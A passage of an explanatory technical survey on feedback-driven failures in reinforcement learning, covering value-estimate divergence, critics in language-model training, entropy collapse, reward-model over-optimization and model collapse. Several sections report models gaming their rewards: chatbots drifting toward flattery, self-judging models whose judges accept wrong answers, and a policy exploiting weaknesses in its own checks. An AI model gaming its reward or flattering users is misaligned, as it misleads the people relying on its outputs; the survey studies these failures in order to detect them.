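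These experiments offer good evidence that recommenders change what people see and choose, and some evidence that they can modestly shift particular attitudes. They offer little evidence that ordinary recommendations transform most users within weeks. Effects over years could be larger. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of showing more or fewer advertisements could more than double between two months and one year. That experiment concerned tolerance for advertising, not political or cultural taste, but it is a reason not to treat a null result from a short experiment as final.

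*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting such changes before a recommender is deployed. A model trained on past interactions estimates how users' preferences would develop with the new recommender and without any recommender. The method has worked in simulation, where the true preferences are known. On a real platform, researchers could check the predictions by randomly assigning people to different recommenders and occasionally showing everyone the same randomly chosen items. If the groups come to react differently to these items, and neither group has lost more users than the other, the recommenders have changed how people respond rather than only learned their existing tastes.

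## Value estimates that learn from themselves

Bootstrapping can make learning unstable even when every reward is fixed. To estimate the value of a state, which is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, discounted by γ per step, an algorithm could wait until an attempt ends, add up the rewards and move its estimate towards the total. With bootstrapping, it instead updates the estimate after a single step:

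V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. Using V(s′) in the target, r + γ·V(s′), is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent update without waiting for the full return and usually makes the updates less noisy, but any error in V(s′) passes into V(s). Bootstrapping is also the best-understood source of true divergence in reinforcement learning.

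Bootstrapping alone does not make value estimates unstable. Suppose a state always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 each time. With γ = 0.9, replacing the estimate x with its target at each step gives x(t+1) = 1 + 0.9·x(t). By the slope rule, the estimate settles at the true value, 10. Bootstrapped estimates can become unstable when several states share parameters.

### Two states that share a weight

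Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, analyse an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. It has two states, and the first always leads to the second. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The learner has a single adjustable number, w, and estimates the two values as w and 2w. If it updates only the first state, the target is γ·2w and

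w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w·[1 + α(2γ − 1)]

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 10, the target is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the update raises w to 10.8. This also raises the second state's estimate to 21.6 and the next target to 19.44, so the gap between estimate and target grows from 8 to 8.64. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its initial value. The factor is above 1 for any positive α whenever γ is above ½, so a lower learning rate only slows the growth.

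Suppose that the second state leads to the end of the attempt, where the value is 0, and that the learner updates this state too. Raising w by 1 raises the second estimate by 2, so the update changes w to w + α·(0 − 2w)·2, or 0.6w. One update of each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, and the estimates shrink towards 0. They still shrink if the learner updates the first state six times as often as the second, but they grow if it updates the first state seven times as often.

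### The deadly triad

The growth requires three ingredients, which researchers call the deadly triad:

- Bootstrapping. If the target were the actual total reward, 0, each update of the first state would multiply w by 0.9.
- Function approximation, which means that states share parameters. If each state had its own estimate, updating the first would leave the second unchanged, and the first would settle at 0.9 times the second.
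- Off-policy data, which means that the learner trains on states in different proportions from those that the policy it is evaluating would produce. An agent that visits the first state always visits the second one next, so updates along its actual path would correct w.

Updating both states equally often does not always stop w from growing. In the original version of the example, the second state usually leads back to itself but sometimes ends the attempt. If it ends the attempt 1% of the time, the agent spends an average of 100 steps there for each visit to the first state. One update of the first state and 100 of the second reduce w to about 1% of its previous size. But if the learner updates both states equally often, w grows by about 3% with each pair of updates.

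Off-policy data is hard to avoid. Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the action that looks best, even though the agent sometimes takes other actions to explore, and many algorithms reuse old experience. Bista notes that the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games, combines all three ingredients. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, explains that neural networks recognise features of states instead of individual states, so changing one state's value also changes the values of other states. It adds that even on-policy training can diverge.

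Leemon Baird's counterexample, published in 1995, shows that value estimates can diverge even when there are enough parameters to represent the true values exactly. It has seven states and eight weights. The estimated value of state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. All rewards are 0, and γ is 0.99. The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state and would stay there, but the learner updates all seven states equally often.

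Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. The first six estimates are 3, the seventh is 12, and every state's target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The updates from the first six states raise the shared weight w₈ much more than the seventh state's update lowers it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and updates averaged over the states, one pass raises the first six estimates by 0.13 and the seventh by 0.15, so the gap between them widens. The weights eventually grow without limit at any learning rate.

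### Freezing the target

DQN reduces the feedback with a target network, a copy of the value network that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally. In the two-state example, suppose the learner updates only the first state and refreshes the copy every 100 updates. While the copy stays at its old value w⁻, w approaches 2γw⁻, or 1.8w⁻, so w grows 1.8-fold in 100 updates instead of 2,200-fold. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the target network slows the divergence in this example but does not stop it.

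*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise concludes that target networks make learning steadier but don't change where it ends up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a more favourable result from 2023 by Fellows and others, that updates become stable if the copy stays frozen for long enough, even with neural networks and off-policy data. This result must need further conditions, because in the two-state example a longer freeze only brings the factor closer to 1.8.

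The survey also describes a 2021 proof by Zhang and others that a target network with linear function approximation converges to a regularized solution. In the two-state example, adding a regularization penalty of (λ/2)·w² changes the factor from 1.8 to 1.8/(1 + λ), so w shrinks once λ is above 0.8. But when the true values are not zero, such a penalty also pulls the estimates away from them, as it did with the predictions in Hardt's retraining model.

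Another remedy is to account for how the target changes with w, which the ordinary update ignores by treating the target as a constant. Standard policy-gradient training makes a similar omission when the reward depends on the policy. Following the full gradient of the squared gap, ½(2γw − w)², would multiply w by 1 − α(2γ − 1)², or 0.936, so w would shrink. According to the survey, gradient temporal-difference methods follow the true gradient of a related error and converge off-policy with linear function approximation. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues noted that such solutions were not widely used in practice.

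### The best of several noisy estimates

Q-learning has another source of error, because its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions:

r + γ·max Q(s′,a)

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. Bootstrapping passes this error back and adds to it at each step. If the same noise persists everywhere and γ is 0.99, the estimates settle at 49.5, the solution of x = 0.99·(x + 0.5). They don't diverge, but they end up far above the true values, which are all 0.

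Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to supply its value. If their errors are independent, the average in this example is 0. In the version for deep networks, the current network picks the action and the target network evaluates it. The target network is an older copy of the current one, so their errors are probably not fully independent. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) instead counters overestimation with pessimistic targets.

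### How often deep Q-networks diverged in 2018

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 versions of DQN on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They classed a run as soft divergence if any value estimate exceeded that limit.

No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning and in 33% with a variant that reduced overestimation but still took its values from the network in training. With double Q-learning, which both reduced overestimation and took its values from a target network, it occurred in about 10%. Overestimation and the moving target therefore both contributed.

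Soft divergence was less common when targets relied less on bootstrapping. An n-step target adds up n actual rewards before using an estimate, which has a weight of only γⁿ. With plain Q-learning, 94% of one-step runs soft-diverged, compared with 21% of ten-step runs. Training more often on surprising experiences, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate from 52% to 77%. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, larger networks soft-diverged more often than small ones under plain Q-learning (67% compared with 53%), though the best-performing runs used larger networks.

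Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Adding a second learnable parameter to the two-state example reproduced this pattern, with values that grew at first and then converged to 0. Agents whose estimates showed soft divergence usually played poorly. Some played well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the best action still had the highest estimate.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small and lacked several stabilizers developed later. They still show that the triad can cause divergence but does not always do so.

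### Greedy policies that keep switching

Value-based learners can also oscillate while their estimates stay bounded, which researchers call chattering. Young and Sutton (2020) give a simple example in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. An agent can take a left path through states B and D, which earns 0 in total, or a right path through C and E, which earns 2. B and E share one value estimate, and C and D share another. Each time the agent learns the exact values on its current path, the first state of the other path looks better, so it switches.

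| Current path | True values on it | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | B = 0, D = 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| Right | C = 2, E = 3 | 3 | 2 | left |

The agent alternates between the paths forever. On the left path, the estimate for C really describes D, and on the right path, the estimate for B describes E. The learner doesn't bootstrap, its data always come from its current policy, and the rewards are fixed. However, the policy determines which states the learner evaluates accurately.

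The result is worse if D is worth −1 instead of 1 and the rewards on the left path still add up to 0. The left path then looks better whichever path the agent is on, so the agent settles on the worse path from any starting policy. Young and Sutton show that the same failures can occur with bootstrapping and with neural networks.

Chattering does not always lead to divergence. Gordon proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights stay within a bounded region for SARSA(0), an on-policy relative of Q-learning, and for the algorithm behind the backgammon program TD-Gammon. The proof does not establish how good the policies in that region are.

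### Stabilizing larger value networks

*TQL* (2026), a study of transformers trained on recorded data, reports that making a value network larger still often makes it worse. It attributes much of the problem to attention collapse, in which the network concentrates on very few parts of its input, and finds that preventing this collapse lets performance improve with size.

Layer normalization, a common stabilizer, rescales the activity within each layer to a standard mean and spread. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that it stood out among architectural changes and helped value networks under every training approach tested, but was not enough on its own to make very large networks work.

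Other methods normalize the values themselves. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the loss by the variance of the value estimates in each batch. In its experiments, this stopped the values from growing. Because the division only rescales the updates, it does not move the fixed point and cannot make an unstable one stable. In the two-state example, dividing each update of the first state by w² would still let w grow, but only from 1 to about 4 in 100 updates, instead of to 2,200.

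*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) traces instability to recursive bootstrapping, noise that changes which action looks best, and networks that gradually lose their ability to learn. It argues that no single remedy is enough and recommends controlling all three together.

### Critics for language models

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a value network, called the critic, alongside the language model. The critic estimates the expected final reward from each partial answer, which lets the algorithm assign credit to individual tokens. A setting λ controls how much the algorithm bootstraps. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point. At lower values, the critic's later estimates partly replace the final reward.

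Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that a little bootstrapping could make training unstable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full reward. With a variant of PPO, training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99. At λ = 0.99, the final reward's weight for a token 1,000 places before the end of an answer falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the critic's errors largely determine the update.

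The critic had also been predicting values outside the possible range of rewards, 0 to 1. Restricting it to that range made training stable even at λ = 0.99. The researchers then replaced the critic's bootstrapped targets with the final reward itself, which made training faster and even more stable. A standard check had not revealed the problem with the bootstrapped targets. The critic explained nearly all of their variance, which was easy because they contained its own earlier estimates, but it fit the actual rewards much less well.

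A different approach is to train the critic as a classifier. *Start Classifying* (2026) divides the range of values into 101 bins, has the critic predict a probability for each, and uses the probability-weighted average of the bin values as the estimate. It spreads each training target over several neighbouring bins. The table compares critics for Qwen2.5-Math-7B by the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

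| What the critic learns to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single number, with squared error | 15.88% |
| Success or failure (two classes) | 15.50% |
| One exact bin | 14.86% |
| The two nearest bins | 17.55% |
| Several neighbouring bins | 18.74% |

Classification alone did not help, so the gain seems to come from training on neighbouring bins. These runs used λ = 1 for the policy, so the result is evidence that the estimates became more accurate, but not that the problems of bootstrapping were solved. Work outside language models also supports such losses. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical reasons why these losses can lead to better policies than squared error. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that such a loss was crucial in tests that removed parts of the method one at a time.

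Training can still be unstable with a better loss. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, studied the common practice of ignoring answers that reach the length limit. If the critic also ignores them, training improves the average reward of finished answers and gives the model no direct reason to finish. Suppose unfinished answers earn nothing. A model that finishes 80% of its answers with an average reward of 0.5 earns 0.4 overall, while one that finishes 10% with an average of 0.9 earns 0.09 overall, despite its higher average on finished answers. In one of their runs, nearly all answers eventually hit the limit.

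The method keeps unfinished answers in the critic's training, gives less weight to prompts with very variable rewards, and uses smaller batches for the critic. It was the only method compared that stayed stable on coding, mathematics and search tasks. The others included ordinary PPO and a critic trained by classification. Each method had only one run per task.

### Training without a critic

GRPO avoids the problem by comparing each answer's reward with the average for its group, so it needs no critic and does no bootstrapping, but feedback from the reward itself remains. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) explains that many practitioners chose methods without a critic because accurate critics are difficult and expensive to train for large language models. It proposes a critic that reasons in words before giving its estimate.

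Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO usually caught up as the number increased. They explain this with a formula for how closely an update from B attempts points in the ideal direction, measured by the cosine:

c / √(1 + ν/B)

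Here c is the alignment of the average update and ν measures the noise. A critic can lower ν, but bootstrapping from an imperfect critic also lowers c. Suppose c is 0.8 and ν is 100 with a critic, and c is 1 and ν is 400 without one. With 16 attempts, the cosine is 0.30 with the critic and 0.20 without it. With 1,024 attempts, it is 0.76 with the critic and 0.85 without it. As with label errors, larger batches average out the noise but not the critic's systematic errors.

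The training runs mostly fit this account. In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update. With 1,024 or more attempts, GRPO beat the version of PPO that bootstrapped most and at least matched the others. On long terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. On the hardest simulated control tasks, PPO with light bootstrapping still led at the largest batch size, 65,536.

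Either method can require less computation. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours compared with 342). At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. A critic is therefore most useful when each attempt takes a lot of computation, provided it does not rely too heavily on its own estimates.

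## How the cases compare with each other and with other failures of reinforcement learning

A value estimate that learns from itself can grow without limit, while a model trained on its own votes often ends up giving a single answer. The table compares these two cases with the other seven.

| Case | What refers to itself | Typical end | What decides it | Early warning | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
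| Voting and confidence rewards | Reward comes from the model's own answers | Collapse onto the early favourite | Whether the favourite is right; length of training | Reward rises while accuracy on a few labelled problems falls | Reference answers |
| Many problems in one network | Votes on some problems change answers to others | One answer to everything | Number of problems, coupling, initial certainty | One answer spreads across unrelated problems | Reference answers |
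| Agreement reward with exploration | Same reward, opposed by a bonus for variety | Collapsed or spread out | Strength of the bonus; starting policy | Majority answers change often, then stop changing | A verifier that can pick out rare correct answers |
| Self-judging | Model grades its own answers | High approval, flat accuracy | How many answers are wrong, and how many of those the judge accepts | Judge accepts more answers known to be wrong | Checking programs, or a stronger judge that answers first |
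| Self-written problems | Proposer's reward depends on the solver | Collapse or plateau | Whether faulty problems reach the solver | More faulty or repetitive problems | Running the code; a proof checker |
| Retraining after deployment | Policy changes its environment | Alternation, or a stable but sometimes poor policy | Strength of the response relative to the curvature | Successive policies get no closer together | Trial deployments |
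| Rewards that depend on action probabilities | Reward depends on the whole policy | Cycles, or a stable but poor policy | Which ratifiable policies exist and attract the learner | Preferred action keeps switching | Measured rewards of whole policies |
| Recommenders and chatbots | Users react to earlier outputs | Flattery, or changed users | Whether approval tracks benefit; whether users change or leave | Groups react differently to the same random items | Randomized experiments, long-term outcomes |
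| Bootstrapped values | Targets contain the learner's own estimates | Divergence, inflated values or chattering | Combination of bootstrapping, shared parameters and off-policy data | Estimates exceed the highest possible return | Actual returns |

### How the reward responds to the policy

Much of the difference between these outcomes comes from how an action's advantage changes as the policy takes it more often. Suppose a policy takes action a with probability p and action b otherwise, and let g(p) be the reward for a minus the reward for b.

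| Example | g(p) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reward with two answers | 2p − 1 | the early leader takes over |
| Death in Damascus (staying minus fleeing) | 10 − 20p | an even mix, or endless switching |
| Newcomb's problem (one-boxing minus two-boxing) | −5 | always two-boxing |

Under the agreement reward, g rises with p, so a small lead for either action grows. In Death in Damascus, g falls with p, so a learner that adjusts gradually can settle at the balance point, but one that always jumps to the better action keeps switching. In Newcomb's problem, g is constant, so the learner moves steadily to two-boxing. Training looks stable, but the learner earns 5 instead of 10.

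The remedy depends on which pattern applies. The slope rule implies that smaller updates can stop a learner from overshooting a balance point but only delay the takeover by an early leader. Weak KL penalties and target networks can also delay failure without removing the feedback.

Some of the shared vocabulary, such as "stable", is misleading. Designers who retrain deployed models want a stable policy, but under majority voting the stable policies are the collapsed ones. Encouraging variety leads the navigation service to the best division of traffic between its two roads, but it can also leave a model with ten possible answers guessing at random.

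A few of the cases are also less self-dependent than they seem. Zhou's frozen judge accepted the trained model's errors, and the simulated chatbot users followed the same rules in every round. In both cases, training exploited a weakness that was there from the start. Four other failures look similar but don't require a self-dependent reward.

### Entropy loss under verified rewards

Policies also lose entropy when every reward comes from an answer key. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates brought 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the total gain in accuracy. They found that one formula fitted all the runs:

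R = b − a·e^H

Here R is accuracy on validation problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a when H falls to 0. With illustrative values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, accuracy is 35% at an entropy of 0.6 and 57% at 0.1, and the ceiling is 60%. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

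The reward is fixed, but the size of each update depends on the policy. The ordinary gradient changes the logit of each answer a at a rate of π(a)·[r(a) − J], where J is the average reward. Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities of 40% and 10%, and wrong ones make up the other 50%. J is then 0.5, so the logits of the two correct solutions rise at rates of 0.2 and 0.05. Both earn the same reward, but the more common one's lead grows because the model samples it more often. The main difference from a majority vote is that a wrong answer gains nothing from being common.

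Cui and colleagues describe the general effect as a covariance between how probable a token already is and how much its logit changes. Entropy falls when the logits that rise mostly belong to tokens that were already probable. If a model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, raising the first token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.500 to 0.478, while raising the second's by 0.1 increases it to 0.522. Early in training, the model's confident choices are often correct, so most updates raise the logits of probable tokens and lower the entropy.

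They caution that the formula may not be universal, because studies with other models or off-policy data found different patterns. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, show that accuracy can rise without a lasting loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that grew when entropy was below its initial level and shrank when entropy was above it. Entropy fell at first, then recovered to about its starting value, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus. The formula therefore describes training without entropy control and does not set a limit on what a model can learn.

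The algorithm's settings also affect whether entropy collapses. GRPO normally clips its updates, which limits how much it can reinforce a token once that token's probability has changed by a set proportion. Jin and colleagues found that raising the limit on increases from 20% to 28% prevented the collapse, because the probabilities of rare tokens in successful answers could then rise further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that suitable clipping can prevent entropy collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

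### Why total entropy is hard to interpret

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and takes this as a sign that the agent had stopped exploring. But entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two effects with an exact formula. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the entropy of its complete solutions is

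H = h(p) + p·H(correct) + (1 − p)·H(wrong)

where h(p) is the entropy of success versus failure, and the other two terms measure the variety among correct and wrong solutions.

Suppose a model is right half the time, with four equally likely correct solutions and sixteen equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 0.69 + 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.77. If training removes all the errors and keeps the four correct solutions, entropy falls to 1.39. If training instead leaves accuracy at 50% but reduces the correct solutions to one and the wrong ones to four, entropy also falls to 1.39.

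Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method brought entropy close to zero early in training, yet the two models still solved 61% and 71% of MATH-500. Methods with higher entropy were not reliably more accurate. The researchers ran each method only once per model size.

In one of these runs, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, even though the rewards came from an answer key. The model's answers grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a readable final answer fell from 95% to 1%. Once nearly every answer in a group failed, the rewards no longer differed, so training had almost no signal to help it recover. A sudden collapse in accuracy alone therefore does not show that a reward depends on the policy.

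### Over-optimization of a fixed reward model

Many language models are trained on scores from a reward model, which learns from human comparisons of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimizes such scores too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and then optimized language models against the smaller reward models.

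The measured reward kept rising, but true quality peaked and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

R = d·(α − β·ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are fitted constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, true quality peaks at d = 2.7 and is back at its starting level by d = 7.4.

Selecting answers with high scores also selects answers that the reward model overrates. If the errors are independent of true quality, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in score reflects a gain in true quality. True quality would still rise under these assumptions, so the observed fall needs a further cause. For example, the policy may have produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

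Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how far it is worth optimizing. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The policy's distance from the original model should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing the data from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 9%. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model set the standard of quality and much smaller models learned from its labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

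When a model is trained against a fixed reward model, true quality rises and then falls, much as accuracy does during training on majority votes. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty also acted much like early stopping. Unlike a majority vote, a fixed reward model gives the same answer the same score throughout training. Training the reward model on more comparisons can slowly correct its errors, whereas drawing more votes from the same model only measures that model's current preference more accurately.

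### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A policy can also stop improving because its network has become worse at learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks, including image classification and reinforcement learning. With standard methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network.

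This can happen, for example, in networks that use a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training pushes the unit's input below zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, so further training cannot make it active again. As more units become inactive, fewer remain to learn the next task. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small share of little-used units to random values.

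Self-dependent training could reduce a network's plasticity as a side effect, because changing labels or value targets amount to a long sequence of tasks. To test for this, researchers could train the network and a copy saved before training on the same new task with fixed, correct answers. If the trained network learns more slowly than the copy, lost plasticity is at least part of the explanation.

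### Collapse from generated data

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies what is usually called model collapse. When each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, rare content disappears first, and later generations drift further from the original data.

Sampling alone can cause collapse. Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of a text and each generation learns from 1,000 words written by the previous one. The word has a 37% chance of being missing from that sample, and a model that exactly reproduces the sample's frequencies will then never use it again. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of m words, the chance that two randomly chosen words differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/m per generation, on average.

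No reward favours the common words here, and a word's expected frequency in each generation equals its frequency in the previous one. The collapse comes from random sampling error, so larger samples slow it. Under majority voting, larger samples can speed up the collapse, as happened when He and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem to 32. Changing the number of samples could therefore help to distinguish the two failures.

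Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse results from replacing the old data in each generation, and that it does not occur if new data accumulate alongside the original real data. Estimating an average shows why. If each generation uses only the latest sample, the sampling errors add up, and after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times the first generation's. If all the data accumulate, the newest sample in generation t is only 1/t of the total, so it adds only 1/t² of the first generation's expected squared error, and these additions sum to at most 1.65 times that error.

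Learning from generated data can also lead to a useful, stable result. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a mathematical model in which successive learners settle on a structured language. The model covers only linear networks, and the paper describes an extension to nonlinear networks as necessary.

### Telling the failures apart

The table gives the pattern that each mechanism would usually produce.

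| Failure | With the source of the reward frozen | Measured reward and true quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote collapse | slows or stops | reward rises, accuracy falls | one answer may spread across problems |
| Entropy loss under verified rewards | continues | both rise, then level off | fewer solutions to each problem |
| Reward-model over-optimization | continues | reward rises, quality peaks and falls | no fixed pattern |
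| Loss of plasticity | continues | both improve less on each new task | no fixed pattern |
| Collapse from generated data | no reward to freeze | predictions of real data get worse | rare content disappears first |

Several studies have frozen part of a loop. Shafayat and colleagues replaced fresh votes with stored ones, which made training more stable. Chae and colleagues left the proposer role untrained in Absolute Zero, and entropy fell more slowly. They suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared network, so the slower fall may result from less training rather than from breaking the loop. Stored votes have a similar problem, since Wilson and colleagues found that they can deliver much less of the verified update.

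A fairer test would compare runs with live, frozen and verified rewards after their policies had moved equally far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. If the failure appears only with the live reward, the feedback is the likely cause. If it also appears with the frozen reward but not with the verified one, the reward was faulty from the start. The studies described here include parts of this comparison, but not all three conditions at matched distances.

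When a model judges its own answers, researchers could save the original judge and answers, then score the old and new answers with both the old and new judges. If the new answers score higher than the old ones with the old judge, they are either better or more convincing, and researchers can use an answer key to tell which. If the old answers score higher with the new judge than with the old one, this indicates that the judge has become more lenient. Zhou ran the first comparison on wrong answers, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports the second. Running both on the same model would show how much the changes in the answers and in the judge each contribute to higher scores.

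Comparing the self-assigned reward with true accuracy is a well-tested check, used by Shafayat and colleagues, He and colleagues, Zhou, and Pu and colleagues. It requires only a small set of problems with known answers. With 170 such problems, about the number Shafayat and colleagues used for early stopping, accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a drop of ten points is fairly easy to detect.

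A gap between the self-assigned reward and the true success rate does not always mean that collapse has begun. He and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and let each model check its own solutions. After about 200 steps, the self-assigned rewards became less accurate as the policy exploited weaknesses in its own checking. Their accuracy later recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout, so stopping training when accuracy first fell would have lost some of the improvement. Checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding a solution, which probably helped.

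Entropy is easy to record and needs no answer key, but a fall in entropy is not enough to identify the failure, because entropy also falls under verified rewards. High initial entropy does not prevent collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, base models from the Qwen and Llama families started with higher entropy than versions already trained on worked examples but collapsed sooner under majority voting.

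The variety of final answers across problems is more informative. One simple measure, offered here as a proposal, would be the entropy of the answers pooled over all problems minus the average entropy of the answers to each problem. It is 4.6 nats for a model that confidently gives a different answer to each of 100 problems, and 0 for a model that answers 1 to all of them. The measure would miss some failures. For example, Ding's small Transformer with the entropy bonus would score well, although its answers had little to do with the sums.

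### A single theory of collapse

Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, tries to explain all such collapses by the single principle that a system learning from its own output loses entropy unless something outside keeps adding it. In each round, the system draws m samples from its current distribution and mixes them with a more varied distribution, the entropy reservoir, which is given weight λ. It then moves to the closest distribution it can represent. This step is called a Bregman projection, after a family of distance measures that includes the KL divergence. The reservoir may be real data, human feedback, a teacher model or a uniform distribution.

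Chen presents two main theorems, both allowing for fitting error. The expected entropy eventually falls to log m or below if there is no reservoir. If there is one, entropy never falls below λ times the reservoir's entropy.

The first theorem is too weak to predict the collapses in earlier sections. With 32 samples, it limits entropy to log 32, or 3.47, but the maximum entropy for ten possible answers, reached by choosing evenly among them, is only 2.30. Chen acknowledges that the theorem implies a loss of variety and not a complete collapse to one output. The proof also assumes that the gradient of negative entropy changes at a bounded rate. For Shannon entropy this rate is 1/p, which grows without bound as an answer's probability p approaches zero, as happens in a collapse.

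The second result is sounder. If the new model fits the mixture exactly, the lower limit on entropy holds, because a mixture of two distributions has at least the weighted average of their entropies. But the limit can be very low. A policy that mixes 95% of one answer with 5% of an even spread over ten answers, including that one, gives that answer 95.5% of the time. This policy satisfies the theorem, yet Hwang and Hwang would count it as collapsed.

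In the language experiment, Chen repeatedly trained a small model, DistilGPT-2, on text it had generated. The table gives the results after nine rounds with random sampling. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and diversity is the share of word pairs that are distinct.

| Training text | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own | 99,108 | 0.42 |
| With 10% real text | 60 | 0.44 |

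Perplexity varied widely between runs without real text, but the damage was typically severe. Diversity was almost the same with and without real text, so the real text must have helped mainly by keeping the model close to real language, not by adding variety. A reservoir of random words would add plenty of entropy but no information about language, so entropy alone cannot explain why real data works.

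The reinforcement learning experiment used a fixed reward with a small peak near the start and a larger one further away. Agents with an entropy bonus found the larger peak, while those with almost no bonus got stuck at the smaller one. This is evidence that exploration helps, but it does not test a reward that depends on the agent's own behaviour. The theory also has no term for how strongly a reward favours the leading answer, so it cannot produce the exploration thresholds that Hwang and Hwang calculated.

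High entropy is not always desirable either. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the even mix has the highest possible entropy but the lowest average reward. Chen leaves open whether a system with a reservoir settles at a fixed point or keeps cycling, so the theory does not explain oscillation. It also does not cover growing value estimates, which are not probability distributions and can diverge while the policy's entropy stays constant.
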